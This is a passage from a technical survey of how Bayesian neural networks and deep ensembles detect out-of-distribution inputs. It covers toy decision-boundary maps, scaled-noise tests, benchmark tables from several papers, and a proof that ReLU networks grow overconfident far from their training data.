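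The mutual-information maps are harder to interpret because the appendix gives their colour range as 4 to 5, although mutual information with two classes can't exceed 0.693 nats. The plotted quantity must differ from the standard one in scale or definition, so the anchored ensemble's good result under this score needs replication. Ulmer and Cinà left out a mean-field BNN because an extensive search found no configuration that trained well.

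### A map on which the Bayesian model does well

Kristiadi and colleagues got different results with the Laplace approximation. They sampled points from separate Gaussian clusters, one per class, and trained a network with three layers of 20 units. The ordinary network was confident everywhere except near the decision boundary. A last-layer Laplace approximation kept the same decision boundary but was confident only near the training points. Applying the approximation to all layers made the confident regions fit more tightly around the data.

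The tests also included temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on validation data. This lowered confidence on the training points but left it high far from them, whereas a tester wants high confidence on the training points and low confidence far away. The result shows that lowering confidence in general is no substitute for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

As a control, described in the appendix, Kristiadi and colleagues gave the last layer a Gaussian of the same width in every direction, without using the training data to shape it. Confidence far from the data still settled below one, but the uncertainty near the data had little structure. Spreading the weights at random is apparently enough to lower confidence far from the data, so a tester also has to check the area around the data before crediting the posterior.

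The evidence from maps is fairly consistent for ensembles and dropout, but it does not extend to every BNN. The studies also used different data and scores, so they cannot by themselves show why the Laplace model did better.

### Placing unfamiliar clusters on purpose

Readers have to judge a map by eye. To get a number, a tester can place clusters of OOD points at chosen positions and count how many the model detects. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) did this with three clusters around two moons in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*. They tested four simple detectors for a single network, not BNNs or ensembles, but their design can be applied directly to both.

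| Detector | What it measures | OOD points it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the mean of the training data in the network's features, adjusted for their spread | cluster A |
| Reconstruction error | how badly the main directions of variation within each class describe the input | clusters A and B |
| Maximum softmax probability | low confidence of the classifier | points on or near the decision boundary |
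| Nearest-neighbour labels | whether the closest training points belong to different classes | cluster C |

Cluster A was far from the training data, and cluster C had neighbours from both classes. Nearest-neighbour labels did better than Mahalanobis distance on cluster C but worse on cluster A, so testing on only one of these clusters would have determined which method ranked higher. Confidence was useful only near the boundary, as expected of a boundary-only model.

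Kaur and colleagues then combined detectors and set a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar points. Softmax probability with Mahalanobis distance detected 62.73% of the OOD points. Nearest-neighbour labels with reconstruction error detected 95.91%, and all four together detected 99.55%. These percentages depend on how many points each cluster contains, since a large cluster near the boundary would improve the result for any confidence score. Reporting each cluster separately avoids this dependence.

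The most useful clusters for testing a BNN or an ensemble would be in the same places as the unfamiliar test points in the first section's example: in the gap between the classes, far out along the boundary, and far out on each side of it.

### How to scale an input

An image has too many dimensions for a map, but a tester can still follow a single line out of the data:

1. Write the image as a list of pixel values x.
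2. Multiply every value by a factor δ, starting at δ = 1 and increasing it step by step.
3. At each step, compute the confidence of the averaged prediction.
4. Repeat for many images and plot the mean confidence and its spread against δ.
5. Compare the value at large δ with 1/K, the confidence of a model that gives K classes equal probability.

The limiting value is the model's asymptotic confidence. In the first section's example with two linear classifiers, multiplying the point (2, 0) by 25 gives (50, 0), where the ensemble was almost certain. Multiplying a point on the vertical boundary would move it along the boundary. Most lines do not follow a boundary, so scaling mainly tests inputs that are far from both the data and the boundary.

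Preprocessing can spoil the test. If the software rescales each image to a standard contrast, it undoes the multiplication. Batch normalisation, which standardises values inside many networks, causes a similar problem when it takes its averages from the test batch. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that using test-batch averages makes OOD detection artificially easy, even with ordinary images, because a whole batch of OOD inputs has unusual statistics. They used averages from the training data instead and normalised familiar and OOD images in the same way.

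A tester can also scale a single feature, which makes more sense for tables of measurements. A laboratory value recorded in the wrong unit may be 1,000 times too large while everything else in the patient's record is normal. Ulmer and Cinà analysed this case and argued that common uncertainty scores also settle at fixed values as the single feature grows.

### Results with two classes

Kristiadi and colleagues ran the most detailed scaled-input experiments. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for MNIST, and ResNet-18, a deeper one, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. For two-class tests, they picked the pair of classes in each dataset that the network confused most.

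In one experiment, the researchers multiplied the test images by a factor δ. The ordinary network became overconfident at large δ, with or without temperature scaling. With last-layer Laplace, confidence levelled off much closer to 0.5. In another experiment, they created 2,000 images of uniform noise, in which each pixel has a random value, and multiplied them by 100. The table gives mean confidence in per cent, followed by the AUROC for separating noise from familiar images.

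| Two-class data | Ordinary network: familiar | Ordinary network: noise | AUROC | Last-layer Laplace: familiar | Last-layer Laplace: noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 79.4 | 67.5 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 11.3 | 76.4 | 50.6 | 99.5 |
| SVHN | 99.4 | 98.8 | 50.5 | 80.7 | 51.2 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 66.7 | 53.5 | 93.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the Laplace approximation lowered confidence on noise from 98.9% to 50.6%, almost the ideal value. But it also lowered confidence on familiar CIFAR-10 images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The predicted classes stayed the same, so accuracy did not change.

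The AUROCs of the ordinary networks are less reliable than they look. On SVHN, the standard deviation over ten trials was 42.3 percentage points, so the average of 50.5% does not represent a typical run. On MNIST, temperature scaling raised the AUROC from 0.2% to 45.1%, although dividing two-class logits by a constant cannot change the order of the confidences. Rounding probably explains this. When logits are huge, the computer stores many confidences as exactly 1, and these ties pull the AUROC towards 50%. Ranking the inputs by their logits would avoid the ties.

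### Results with more classes, and the MNIST exception

For the full datasets, Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied the noise by 2,000 and compared last-layer Laplace with two approximations that cover all layers. The diagonal version treats all weights as independent. The Kronecker-factored version builds each layer's covariance from two smaller matrices, which keeps some of the correlations between weights in that layer. Each cell gives mean confidence on noise in per cent, with the AUROC in brackets.

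| Training data | Ordinary network | Last-layer | Diagonal | Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 (0.1) | 99.9 (9.6) | 84.9 (53.7) | 55.6 (97.3) |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 (10.9) | 17.4 (100.0) | 60.7 (89.6) | 61.8 (87.6) |
| SVHN | 98.7 (11.9) | 27.5 (99.6) | 60.8 (92.8) | 62.4 (94.0) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 (2.8) | 5.9 (99.9) | 41.5 (84.2) | 37.1 (84.2) |

Last-layer Laplace was clearly the best method on three of the datasets but the worst of the three approximations on MNIST, where its confidence was 99.9% on noise and 98.4% on real digits. It usually ranked noise as more familiar than a digit. The diagonal version gave noise and digits almost the same confidence, and only the Kronecker-factored version separated them well.

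In the main text, Kristiadi and colleagues describe all the Bayesian methods as performing well on far-away noise, without mentioning the exception. In the appendix, they acknowledge that last-layer Laplace is less effective on MNIST and suggest that the architecture and training may have produced a posterior that is too narrow. That explanation fits the moderation formula in the first section. But MNIST was the only dataset they tested with LeNet, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the network.

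The diagonal and Kronecker-factored versions gave similar results outside MNIST, which suggests that the correlations made little difference there. Both needed far more computation than last-layer Laplace, taking 100 and 151 seconds respectively to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 seconds. Last-layer Laplace was the fastest method, but it failed on MNIST.

In a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) scaled 1,000 test images from each dataset. They found that an ordinary last-layer Laplace network never reached uniform confidence, even at large scaling factors. It came close on some datasets but stayed far above the ideal 10% on MNIST.

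Other BNNs also stayed above 10%, the confidence a ten-class model should give when it has no information about an input, though they were well below near-certainty. With noise scaled by 2,000, Kronecker-factored Laplace had a mean confidence of 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and 63.4% on SVHN, close to the earlier results. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected during training, had 63.5% and 50.2%. A network with a GP as its last layer had 46.4% and 49.1%.

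None of these experiments applied large scaling factors to a deep ensemble. The follow-up did test ensembles on uniform noise without scaling, where every pixel stays in its normal range. Mean confidence on this noise, in per cent, was:

| Training data | Ordinary network | Deep ensemble | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 39.1 |
| SVHN | 68.9 | 48.1 | 41.0 |

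The ensemble helped on SVHN, made no real difference on MNIST and did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble accepted 86.0% of the noise images, compared with 26.2% for the single network. So an ensemble can be overconfident even on unscaled noise, though how overconfident varies a lot between datasets.

### How much artificial inputs can prove

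A pixel that normally ranges from 0 to 1 can reach 2,000 after scaling, a value no camera or image file would produce. Kristiadi and colleagues admit that their scaled noise is no longer in image space, but consider it useful for studying problems whose inputs have no upper limit. Scaled noise is a reasonable test of how a model extrapolates, but it is too easy as a test of detection, because a program that checks whether any pixel exceeds 1 would catch nearly every such image without a neural network.

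The tuning also favoured the Bayesian models. The width of a Laplace posterior depends partly on the prior variance. Kristiadi and colleagues chose this variance after training, looking for a value that gave high probability to the correct labels of familiar validation images and high entropy to uniform noise. The test then used the same kind of noise, multiplied by 100 or 2,000. The ordinary network had no comparable adjustment, and temperature scaling used only familiar images. A fairer test would tune on one kind of OOD input and report results on another. The failure on MNIST is more convincing because it occurred despite the favourable tuning.

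The appendix includes a harder test that stays within the range of real pixels. Kristiadi and colleagues started from uniform noise and changed each pixel by at most 0.3 to increase the ordinary network's confidence as much as possible. Last-layer Laplace gave the resulting images 99.7% confidence on CIFAR-10, 97.6% on SVHN and 100.0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-100. The all-layer versions were hardly better, except for the Kronecker-factored one on MNIST, at 91.3%. These are worst cases, and a random noise image would usually get less confidence, but the Bayesian versions were overconfident even though the search targeted the ordinary network. Low confidence on inputs scaled by 2,000 therefore does not guarantee low confidence on every meaningless image within the normal pixel range.

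It is not always clear whether a classifier should react to an extreme value. Van Amersfoort and colleagues imagine two features, both drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where only the sign of the first determines the class. The input (1, 1000) is far outside the training data. If the second feature is a medical measurement, a doctor would want a warning. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, ignoring it seems right. The input is OOD in both cases, and the model cannot learn from the training labels which case applies. Testers who scale single features should therefore decide beforehand which ones should trigger a warning.

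Two-dimensional toy maps are also a poor guide to spaces with many dimensions. A grid with 100 steps along each axis has 10,000 points in a plane, but 100⁷⁸⁴ in the space of MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each. Scaling an image tests only one line through that space. Networks trained to separate two crescents in a plane also tend to learn similar boundaries, because a simple one is easy to find and leaves little room for variation.

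Van Amersfoort and colleagues' own results show that a map can be a poor predictor of performance on images. Their ensemble failed on the two moons dataset, but with CIFAR-10 as familiar data and SVHN as OOD data, an ensemble of five networks reached an AUROC of 93.3%, against 92.7% for DUQ and 90.6% for a single network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that more complex data allow the members to differ more while still fitting well. With Fashion-MNIST as familiar data and MNIST as OOD data, DUQ outperformed the ensemble, as it had on the map, with an AUROC of 95.5% against 86.1%.

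## Testing with real unfamiliar data

Most published tests take their unfamiliar inputs from a second real dataset. Unlike scaled noise, these inputs resemble what a model might receive in use, but the tester can't control where they lie relative to the decision boundary. A model can fail such a test without being confident far from the boundary, so a poor result is harder to interpret than a map that shows high confidence there.

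### The standard procedure

1. Train the model on one dataset and keep its test set as the familiar inputs.
2. Choose a second dataset whose classes do not appear in the first.
3. Resize and normalise both sets in the same way.
4. Compute the uncertainty score for every input in both sets.
5. Report AUROC or FPR95 for each OOD dataset, averaged over several training runs.

Step 2 is difficult because different datasets can contain the same classes. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) trained a single network on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. The network trained on house numbers (SVHN) had an AUROC of 97.1% when the OOD data were images of clothing, but only 81.2% when they were the handwritten digits of MNIST. Both SVHN and MNIST contain the digits 0 to 9, so a network that confidently labels a handwritten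 7 as a 7 is right, but its confidence lowers its AUROC.

Large photograph collections have a similar problem. OOD sets for ImageNet often contained objects from ImageNet's own 1,000 classes. For NINCO, a newer set of 5,879 images, researchers inspected every image by hand to exclude such objects.

### Near and far datasets

Researchers call an OOD dataset "near" if its subject matter resembles the training data and "far" if it does not. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near and handwritten digits are far. These labels are human judgements about content, and may not match an input's distance from the training data or the decision boundary in the network's representation.

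It is not even a reliable guide to difficulty. In *probly*, a software package with a benchmark of uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested an ensemble of ten ImageNet networks on two near and two far datasets. The near datasets, NINCO and SSB-hard, have classes that closely resemble ImageNet's. The table gives AUROCs based on mutual information, in per cent.

| Model | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Textures (far) | iNaturalist (far) |
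|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 71.7 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Laplace approximation | 70.0 | 87.0 | 84.2 | 79.9 |

NINCO, a near dataset, was easier for the ensemble than both far datasets. Which model performs better also depends on the datasets chosen. Testing on NINCO and Textures would favour the Laplace approximation, while testing on SSB-hard and iNaturalist would favour the ensemble, even though each pair contains one near and one far dataset.

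### Ensembles against single networks

Ensembles usually beat single networks in these tests, but the gap is smaller than the differences between papers. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and SVHN as OOD data, the ensemble's AUROC was 2.7 percentage points higher than the single network's in van Amersfoort and colleagues' paper and 4.7 points higher in Mukhoti and colleagues' paper, but 0.5 points lower in the follow-up paper by Kristiadi and colleagues. The single networks in these three papers scored 90.6%, 93.0% and 95.7% respectively, and Pearce and colleagues' scored 87.0%, so comparing one paper's ensemble with another paper's single network is almost worthless.

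An older comparison by Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) found even less difference between the methods across many dataset pairs. Pearce and colleagues list its average detection accuracies as 72.6% for softmax confidence, 73.5% for Monte Carlo dropout and 72.8% for ensembles.

Kristiadi and colleagues also averaged FPR95 over five OOD datasets for each training set. Lower values are better.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
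|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |

The ensemble was worse than a single network at detecting unfamiliar inputs when trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though it classified familiar images more accurately on all four datasets. Last-layer Laplace detected unfamiliar inputs better than the single network on all four. But one of the five OOD datasets was uniform noise, which affected these results considerably, as the separate results in the appendix show.

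| Familiar → OOD data | Single network's FPR95 | Ensemble's FPR95 | Ensemble's mean confidence on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 29.3 | 37.0 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → scenes (LSUN) | 52.7 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 61.5 | 58.0 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → clothing | 45.3 | 44.1 | 63.0 |
| CIFAR-10 → noise | 26.2 | 86.0 | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 78.9 | 65.5 | 44.7 |
| CIFAR-100 → scenes (LSUN) | 74.7 | 76.0 | 47.1 |
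| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-100 → clothing | 60.8 | 59.6 | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-100 → noise | 55.8 | 94.9 | 45.1 |

The ensemble beat the single network on three of the four real datasets in each group. Without the noise, the two methods tie on CIFAR-10, at about 47%, and the ensemble wins on CIFAR-100 by 69.5% to 73.2%. (The appendix figures do not average exactly to those in the main table, but they favour the same method in every column.)

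FPR95 also makes the failure on noise look worse than AUROC does. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data, the ensemble's AUROC on noise was 92.8%, against 96.7% for the single network. Noise images look much alike, so their scores probably cluster together. If the cluster falls just on the wrong side of FPR95's single threshold, the detector misses nearly all of them.

### Corrupted images

To test covariate shift, testers can blur, brighten or otherwise corrupt familiar test images. The correct labels are still known, so testers can compare confidence with accuracy, which they can't do when an input belongs to none of the classes. Kristiadi and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a standard collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, for this kind of test.

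| Method | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.7 | 73.9 | 14.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.0 | 75.2 | 8.8 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 80.0 | 73.9 | 6.1 |

The ensemble was the most accurate and removed about 40% of the single network's excess confidence. However, the corrupted images still belonged to the classes the networks were trained on. A model can handle a blurred cat well and still be overconfident about an image that belongs to none of its classes.

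### The 2026 ImageNet comparison

Hofman and colleagues compared more than twenty methods in their benchmark, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for some of these methods, averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
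| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.8 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Mean-field BNN | 82.8 | 83.5 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Laplace approximation | 86.8 | 90.1 | 78.5 | 82.1 |
| Ten-network ensemble | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| The same ten networks, credal score | 91.8 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |

The mean-field BNN was worse than a single network in every column, though only barely in the last. Part of this could be because the two were scored differently. The BNN's score was mutual information, which does not work for a single network.

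The last two rows come from the same ten networks. For each class, the lowest and highest probabilities given by any of the networks set a range. The credal score is the difference between the largest and smallest entropy among all probability distributions that stay within these ranges. Changing the score gained 0.8 to 2.4 points without retraining, which is comparable to some of the gaps between methods.

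On ImageNet, all ten ensemble members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only because of randomness in further training. An ensemble trained from separate random starts might do better. But no method in the comparison exceeded 80.6% on the near datasets or 82.8% on the far ones, so recognising unfamiliar photographs at this scale remains unsolved for BNNs, ensembles and the competing methods.

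### Patients, air quality and film reviews

Fewer results exist outside image classification. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* includes three such tests of a low-rank BNN, in which each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices whose entries have a distribution. Weights that share a factor therefore vary together, whereas a mean-field BNN treats all weights as independent.

In the medical test, the networks predicted death in intensive care from 44 measurements taken in a patient's first 48 hours. The training set contained 40,406 records, and the OOD set consisted of 5,357 newborns. In the second test, networks forecast fine-particle pollution in Beijing and then received data from Guangzhou, which has a subtropical climate. In the third, transformers trained to judge whether film reviews were positive received news articles instead. The AUROCs were:

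| Familiar → OOD data | Five-network ensemble | Mean-field BNN | Low-rank BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult patients → newborns | 73.8 | 77.0 | 80.2 |
| Beijing → Guangzhou air | 73.0 | 49.2 | 71.0 |
| Film reviews → news | 65.7 | 62.2 | 64.0 |

These results are weak given how obvious the differences are. A doctor could easily tell a newborn's record from an adult's, and a reader could tell a film review from a news report from a single sentence. Yet in the third test, the ensemble's average mutual information was only 1.55 times as high on news articles as on film reviews.

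The ranking in the medical test is also uncertain, because the ensemble's AUROC had a standard deviation of 6.1 points over five runs. The low-rank BNN's standard deviation was only 1.8 points, but it was worse at predicting death, with an AUROC of 89.5% compared with the ensemble's 92.9%. A hospital choosing between them would have to weigh the BNN's better warnings about unusual patients against its less reliable predictions for ordinary ones.

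### What a low AUROC leaves open

The mean-field BNN did no better than guessing in the air-quality test, where there is no decision boundary because forecasting a pollution level is a regression task. These failures to recognise unfamiliar inputs are therefore not enough to show that a model is uncertain only near a decision boundary.

Classifiers with similar FPR95 scores can miss OOD inputs for different reasons. In the experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, the CIFAR-100 ensemble missed 94.9% of noise images and the MNIST ensemble missed all of them. The MNIST ensemble's mean confidence on noise was 99.9%. The CIFAR-100 ensemble's was only 45.1%, but it was also unsure about many familiar photographs. The threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs therefore had to be low, and most noise images passed it.

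An ensemble can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still be overconfident about them. The MNIST ensemble detected every greyscale CIFAR-10 photograph at the 95% threshold, but its mean confidence on these images of animals and vehicles was 72.7%, far above the ideal 10%. Detection succeeded because its confidence on real digits was even higher, at 99.1%.

To find out whether missed inputs lie far from the boundary, a tester needs the model's confidence on them and preferably their margin. One useful margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two largest averaged probabilities, which is zero on the boundary. With many classes, the margin can be large even when confidence is moderate. Suppose a 100-class model gives 45% to one class and spreads the other 55% evenly. Each of the others then gets about 0.56%, so the top class is 81 times as probable as any of them and the margin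 is 4.4. With the same 45% confidence but 44% on a second class, the input would lie almost on the boundary.

The results on newborns and news articles are based on mutual information, so by themselves they don't show whether the networks were all confident about the missed inputs or all unsure.

### Why real images often land near the boundary

Pearce and colleagues point out that a single softmax network would have an AUROC of about 50% if it could not detect unfamiliar inputs, but published results mostly range from 75% to 99%. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. To explain why single networks do so well, they propose that training pushes many unfamiliar images towards the decision boundary as a side effect.

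A network's last hidden layer turns an image into a feature vector z, and each class k has a weight vector w_k. Ignoring small bias terms, the logit of class k is

z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the feature vector and the class's weight vector. To be flagged at the usual 95% threshold, an OOD image must have lower confidence than 95% of familiar images. With two classes, this means that its feature vector must fall in a strip along the decision boundary. The detector misses anything outside the strip, however far it lies from the training data, so softmax confidence works only if unfamiliar images tend to land inside.

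One reason they do is the arrangement of the classes. Pearce and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the training loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal length and point as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is then −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes. Trained networks come fairly close to this arrangement, which leaves a lot of low-confidence space between the classes.

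An experiment with three MNIST digits supports this. Pearce and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights in different arrangements, trained the rest of the network, and used clothing images as OOD data. The evenly spread arrangement had an AUROC of 98.9%, close to the 98.6% of a normally trained network. Three deliberately poor arrangements had AUROCs between 69.5% and 73.6%, even though all the networks classified more than 99% of digits correctly.

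The other reason is that a deep network acts as a filter. It learns to respond to features that separate its training classes, such as the loops and strokes of digits. Unfamiliar images rarely contain these features in the usual combinations, so ‖z‖ tends to be small and z points in no class's direction. A short feature vector makes all the logits small, and the probabilities move towards equality. A simplified formula for the resulting confidence is

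1 / ( 1 + (K − 1) exp( −‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + max_k cos θ_k) ) )

In one example with three digit classes, a real digit had a feature length of 9.8 and a largest cosine of 0.64, for which the formula gives a confidence above 0.9999. A clothing image had a feature length of 1.3 and a largest cosine of 0.23, for which the formula gives 0.56. The network's actual confidence for the clothing image was 0.61. The formula is meant for ranking inputs, so agreement this close is partly luck.

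The filter can also let unfamiliar images through. When Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three types of clothing, including ankle boots, it consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence. The features that distinguished boots from the other clothes apparently also occurred in digits.

This account also helps explain why overconfidence looks so much worse in two-dimensional maps than in image benchmarks. Two-dimensional inputs have hardly any features to filter, and the simplest way to get far from the data is to scale up a training point. Scaling up an input tends to scale up its feature vector, which raises confidence. Natural photographs cannot become unfamiliar in this way because their pixel values have a limited range.

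### How much of the failure is extrapolation

Pearce and colleagues then examined why softmax confidence misses some unfamiliar images. They compared the entropy of a network's prediction with a density score based on a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training data's feature vectors. The density score flags any input that falls outside the clusters.

If the density score flags an image that entropy misses, the image lies outside the clusters but the network is confident about it. This is extrapolation, the failure that a boundary-only model would show. If both scores miss the image, its features overlap with those of familiar images. The table shows how many AUROC points a single ResNet-18 loses in each case, averaged over four OOD datasets.

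| Familiar data | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of density | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for feature overlap on CIFAR-10, but 10.7 is the value that fits the other numbers.)

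On average, feature overlap was a larger problem than extrapolation, but this average describes neither the greyscale nor the colour datasets well. Extrapolation was the larger problem on both greyscale datasets (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST), and overlap was the larger problem on all three colour datasets.

The split is also approximate. The extrapolation column includes losses from familiar images that are ambiguous and so rightly get low confidence. Pearce and colleagues tuned the density score to maximise its OOD AUROC, which may increase extrapolation's share, but any remaining flaws in the score count as overlap. The experiment used single networks, so the shares may differ for a BNN or an ensemble.

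In a second experiment, they fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, and both causes almost disappeared, with entropy averaging 99.5% and density 100.0%. But these networks had to distinguish subjects as different as satellite images, tumour tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves. Hofman and colleagues' much lower results on ImageNet are a reason not to expect the same success when the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones.

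### Locating the missed inputs

A tester can adapt this diagnosis to a BNN or an ensemble:

1. Set the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar test inputs, and collect the OOD inputs that it also accepts.
2. Record the averaged confidence and margin of each missed input, and compare them with those of familiar inputs. A missed input with a small margin is close to the boundary in the model's output, so it is no evidence of overconfidence far away.
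3. For the confident misses, fit a density to the training features of each network separately, because the networks do not share a feature space. Low density in most networks suggests extrapolation, and high density suggests overlap.
4. Report the number of inputs in each group for every OOD dataset.

An input can have a large margin and still be very close to the boundary if the network's output changes steeply, so the margin does not measure distance in the input space. For two classes, dividing |f| by the length of its gradient with respect to the input roughly gives the distance to the boundary, and the result is exact for a linear classifier. Searching for the smallest change to the input that flips the predicted class takes more computation, but it also works when the boundary is curved.

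## First cause to check: ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines

How a classifier extrapolates far outside its training data depends on its activation function. Most networks in the tests above use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, t) for an input t. Far from the data, the logits of these networks continue in straight lines. As an input moves further in a direction that leads away from the decision boundary, the gap between the logits keeps growing and a single network's confidence approaches 100%. Averaging over many networks lowers that confidence only if enough of them favour different classes.

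### Why one network becomes certain

A ReLU is on when it passes its input through unchanged and off when it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the logits are an affine function of the network's input x, Vx + a, where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a constant vector. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a convex region, meaning the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

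A made-up classifier with one input and two ReLUs shows the effect:

f(x) = 3 max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, −x) − 1

It has three regions. The slope of f is 2 to the left of 0, zero between 0 and 1, and 3 to the right of 1. At x = 2, f is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. At x = 20, f is 56 and the confidence differs from 1 only in the 25th decimal place, whether or not there was any training data beyond x = 2.

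Training data determine where a network bends. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted networks with one hidden layer of 12 ReLUs to the curve x² between −3 and 3. Each unit can add at most one bend. The network had 10 noticeable bends when trained on 5 points and 12 when trained on 150. Its error with 150 points was about one-eighth as large, mostly because the bends were in better places. Outside the training range, a bend does not reduce the training error, so the outermost straight pieces continue.

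Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove the general result for any number of inputs and classes. They follow an input x as a growing factor δ multiplies it:

1. The scaled input δx moves along a straight line. It cannot leave a region and come back, because convexity would place the whole stretch in between inside the region.
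2. The input therefore visits each region at most once. Since the regions are finite in number, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In this last region, the logit of class k is δs_k + a_k, where s_k is the slope of that logit in the direction of x.
4. If class k has the largest slope, its probability is 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(a_j − a_k − δ(s_k − s_j))). Every exponent falls without limit as δ grows, so the probability tends to 1.

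The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, in any region. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant in that region. The theorem also holds only for almost every direction, because it excludes those in which the two steepest classes have exactly the same slope, as happens on a path along a decision boundary. Both conditions are mild. The more serious limitation is that the theorem gives no indication of how large δ must be.

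Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because it only makes the lines less steep. The softmax alone does not cause it either, since a radial basis function (RBF) network with a softmax becomes uncertain far from the training data. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of bumps exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) centred on the training points x_i, and as the bumps fade with distance, the logits become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away this happens. With ten classes, γ = 1 and weights whose absolute differences between any two classes, summed over the training points, are at most 100, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% once the input is at least 2.64 units from the nearest training point.

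### What a Gaussian distribution over the weights changes

In a last-layer approximation, f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) contains the features from the fixed earlier layers and w has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The mean of f is then m = μ·φ(x) and its variance is v = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). The moderation formula from the first section gives an averaged probability of σ(z), where

z = m / √(1 + (π/8)v)

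The earlier layers are also a ReLU network, so in the last region the features φ(x) grow in proportion to δ. The mean m contains one factor of φ(x) and the variance v contains two, so m grows linearly and v quadratically. The square root in the denominator of z makes the denominator grow linearly too, so the growth cancels. If the slope of f has mean s and standard deviation τ, z tends to the constant s / (τ√(π/8)).

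The simplest case has no bias and one weight w with a posterior mean of 2, so f = wδ. The first three rows of the table use posterior standard deviations of 0.2, 1 and 4. The last row shows what would happen if the variance grew as the cube of δ.

| Variance of f | Confidence at δ = 1 | At δ = 10 | At δ = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04δ² (standard deviation of w is 0.2) | 0.88 | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
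| δ² (standard deviation of w is 1) | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 16δ² (standard deviation of w is 4) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| δ³ | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the variance rises from 1 to 10,000 between δ = 1 and δ = 100, yet the confidence increases from 0.84 to 0.96. Rising variance alone therefore does not show that a model's predictions become uncertain. Confidence depends on how large the variance is relative to the square of the mean.

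For very large δ, σ(wδ) is almost 1 if w is positive and almost 0 if it is negative, so the averaged probability tends to the posterior probability that w is positive. This exact limit is 0.977 for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.691 for a standard deviation of 4. The moderation formula gives 0.961 and 0.690, so it slightly understates the confidence in the first case.

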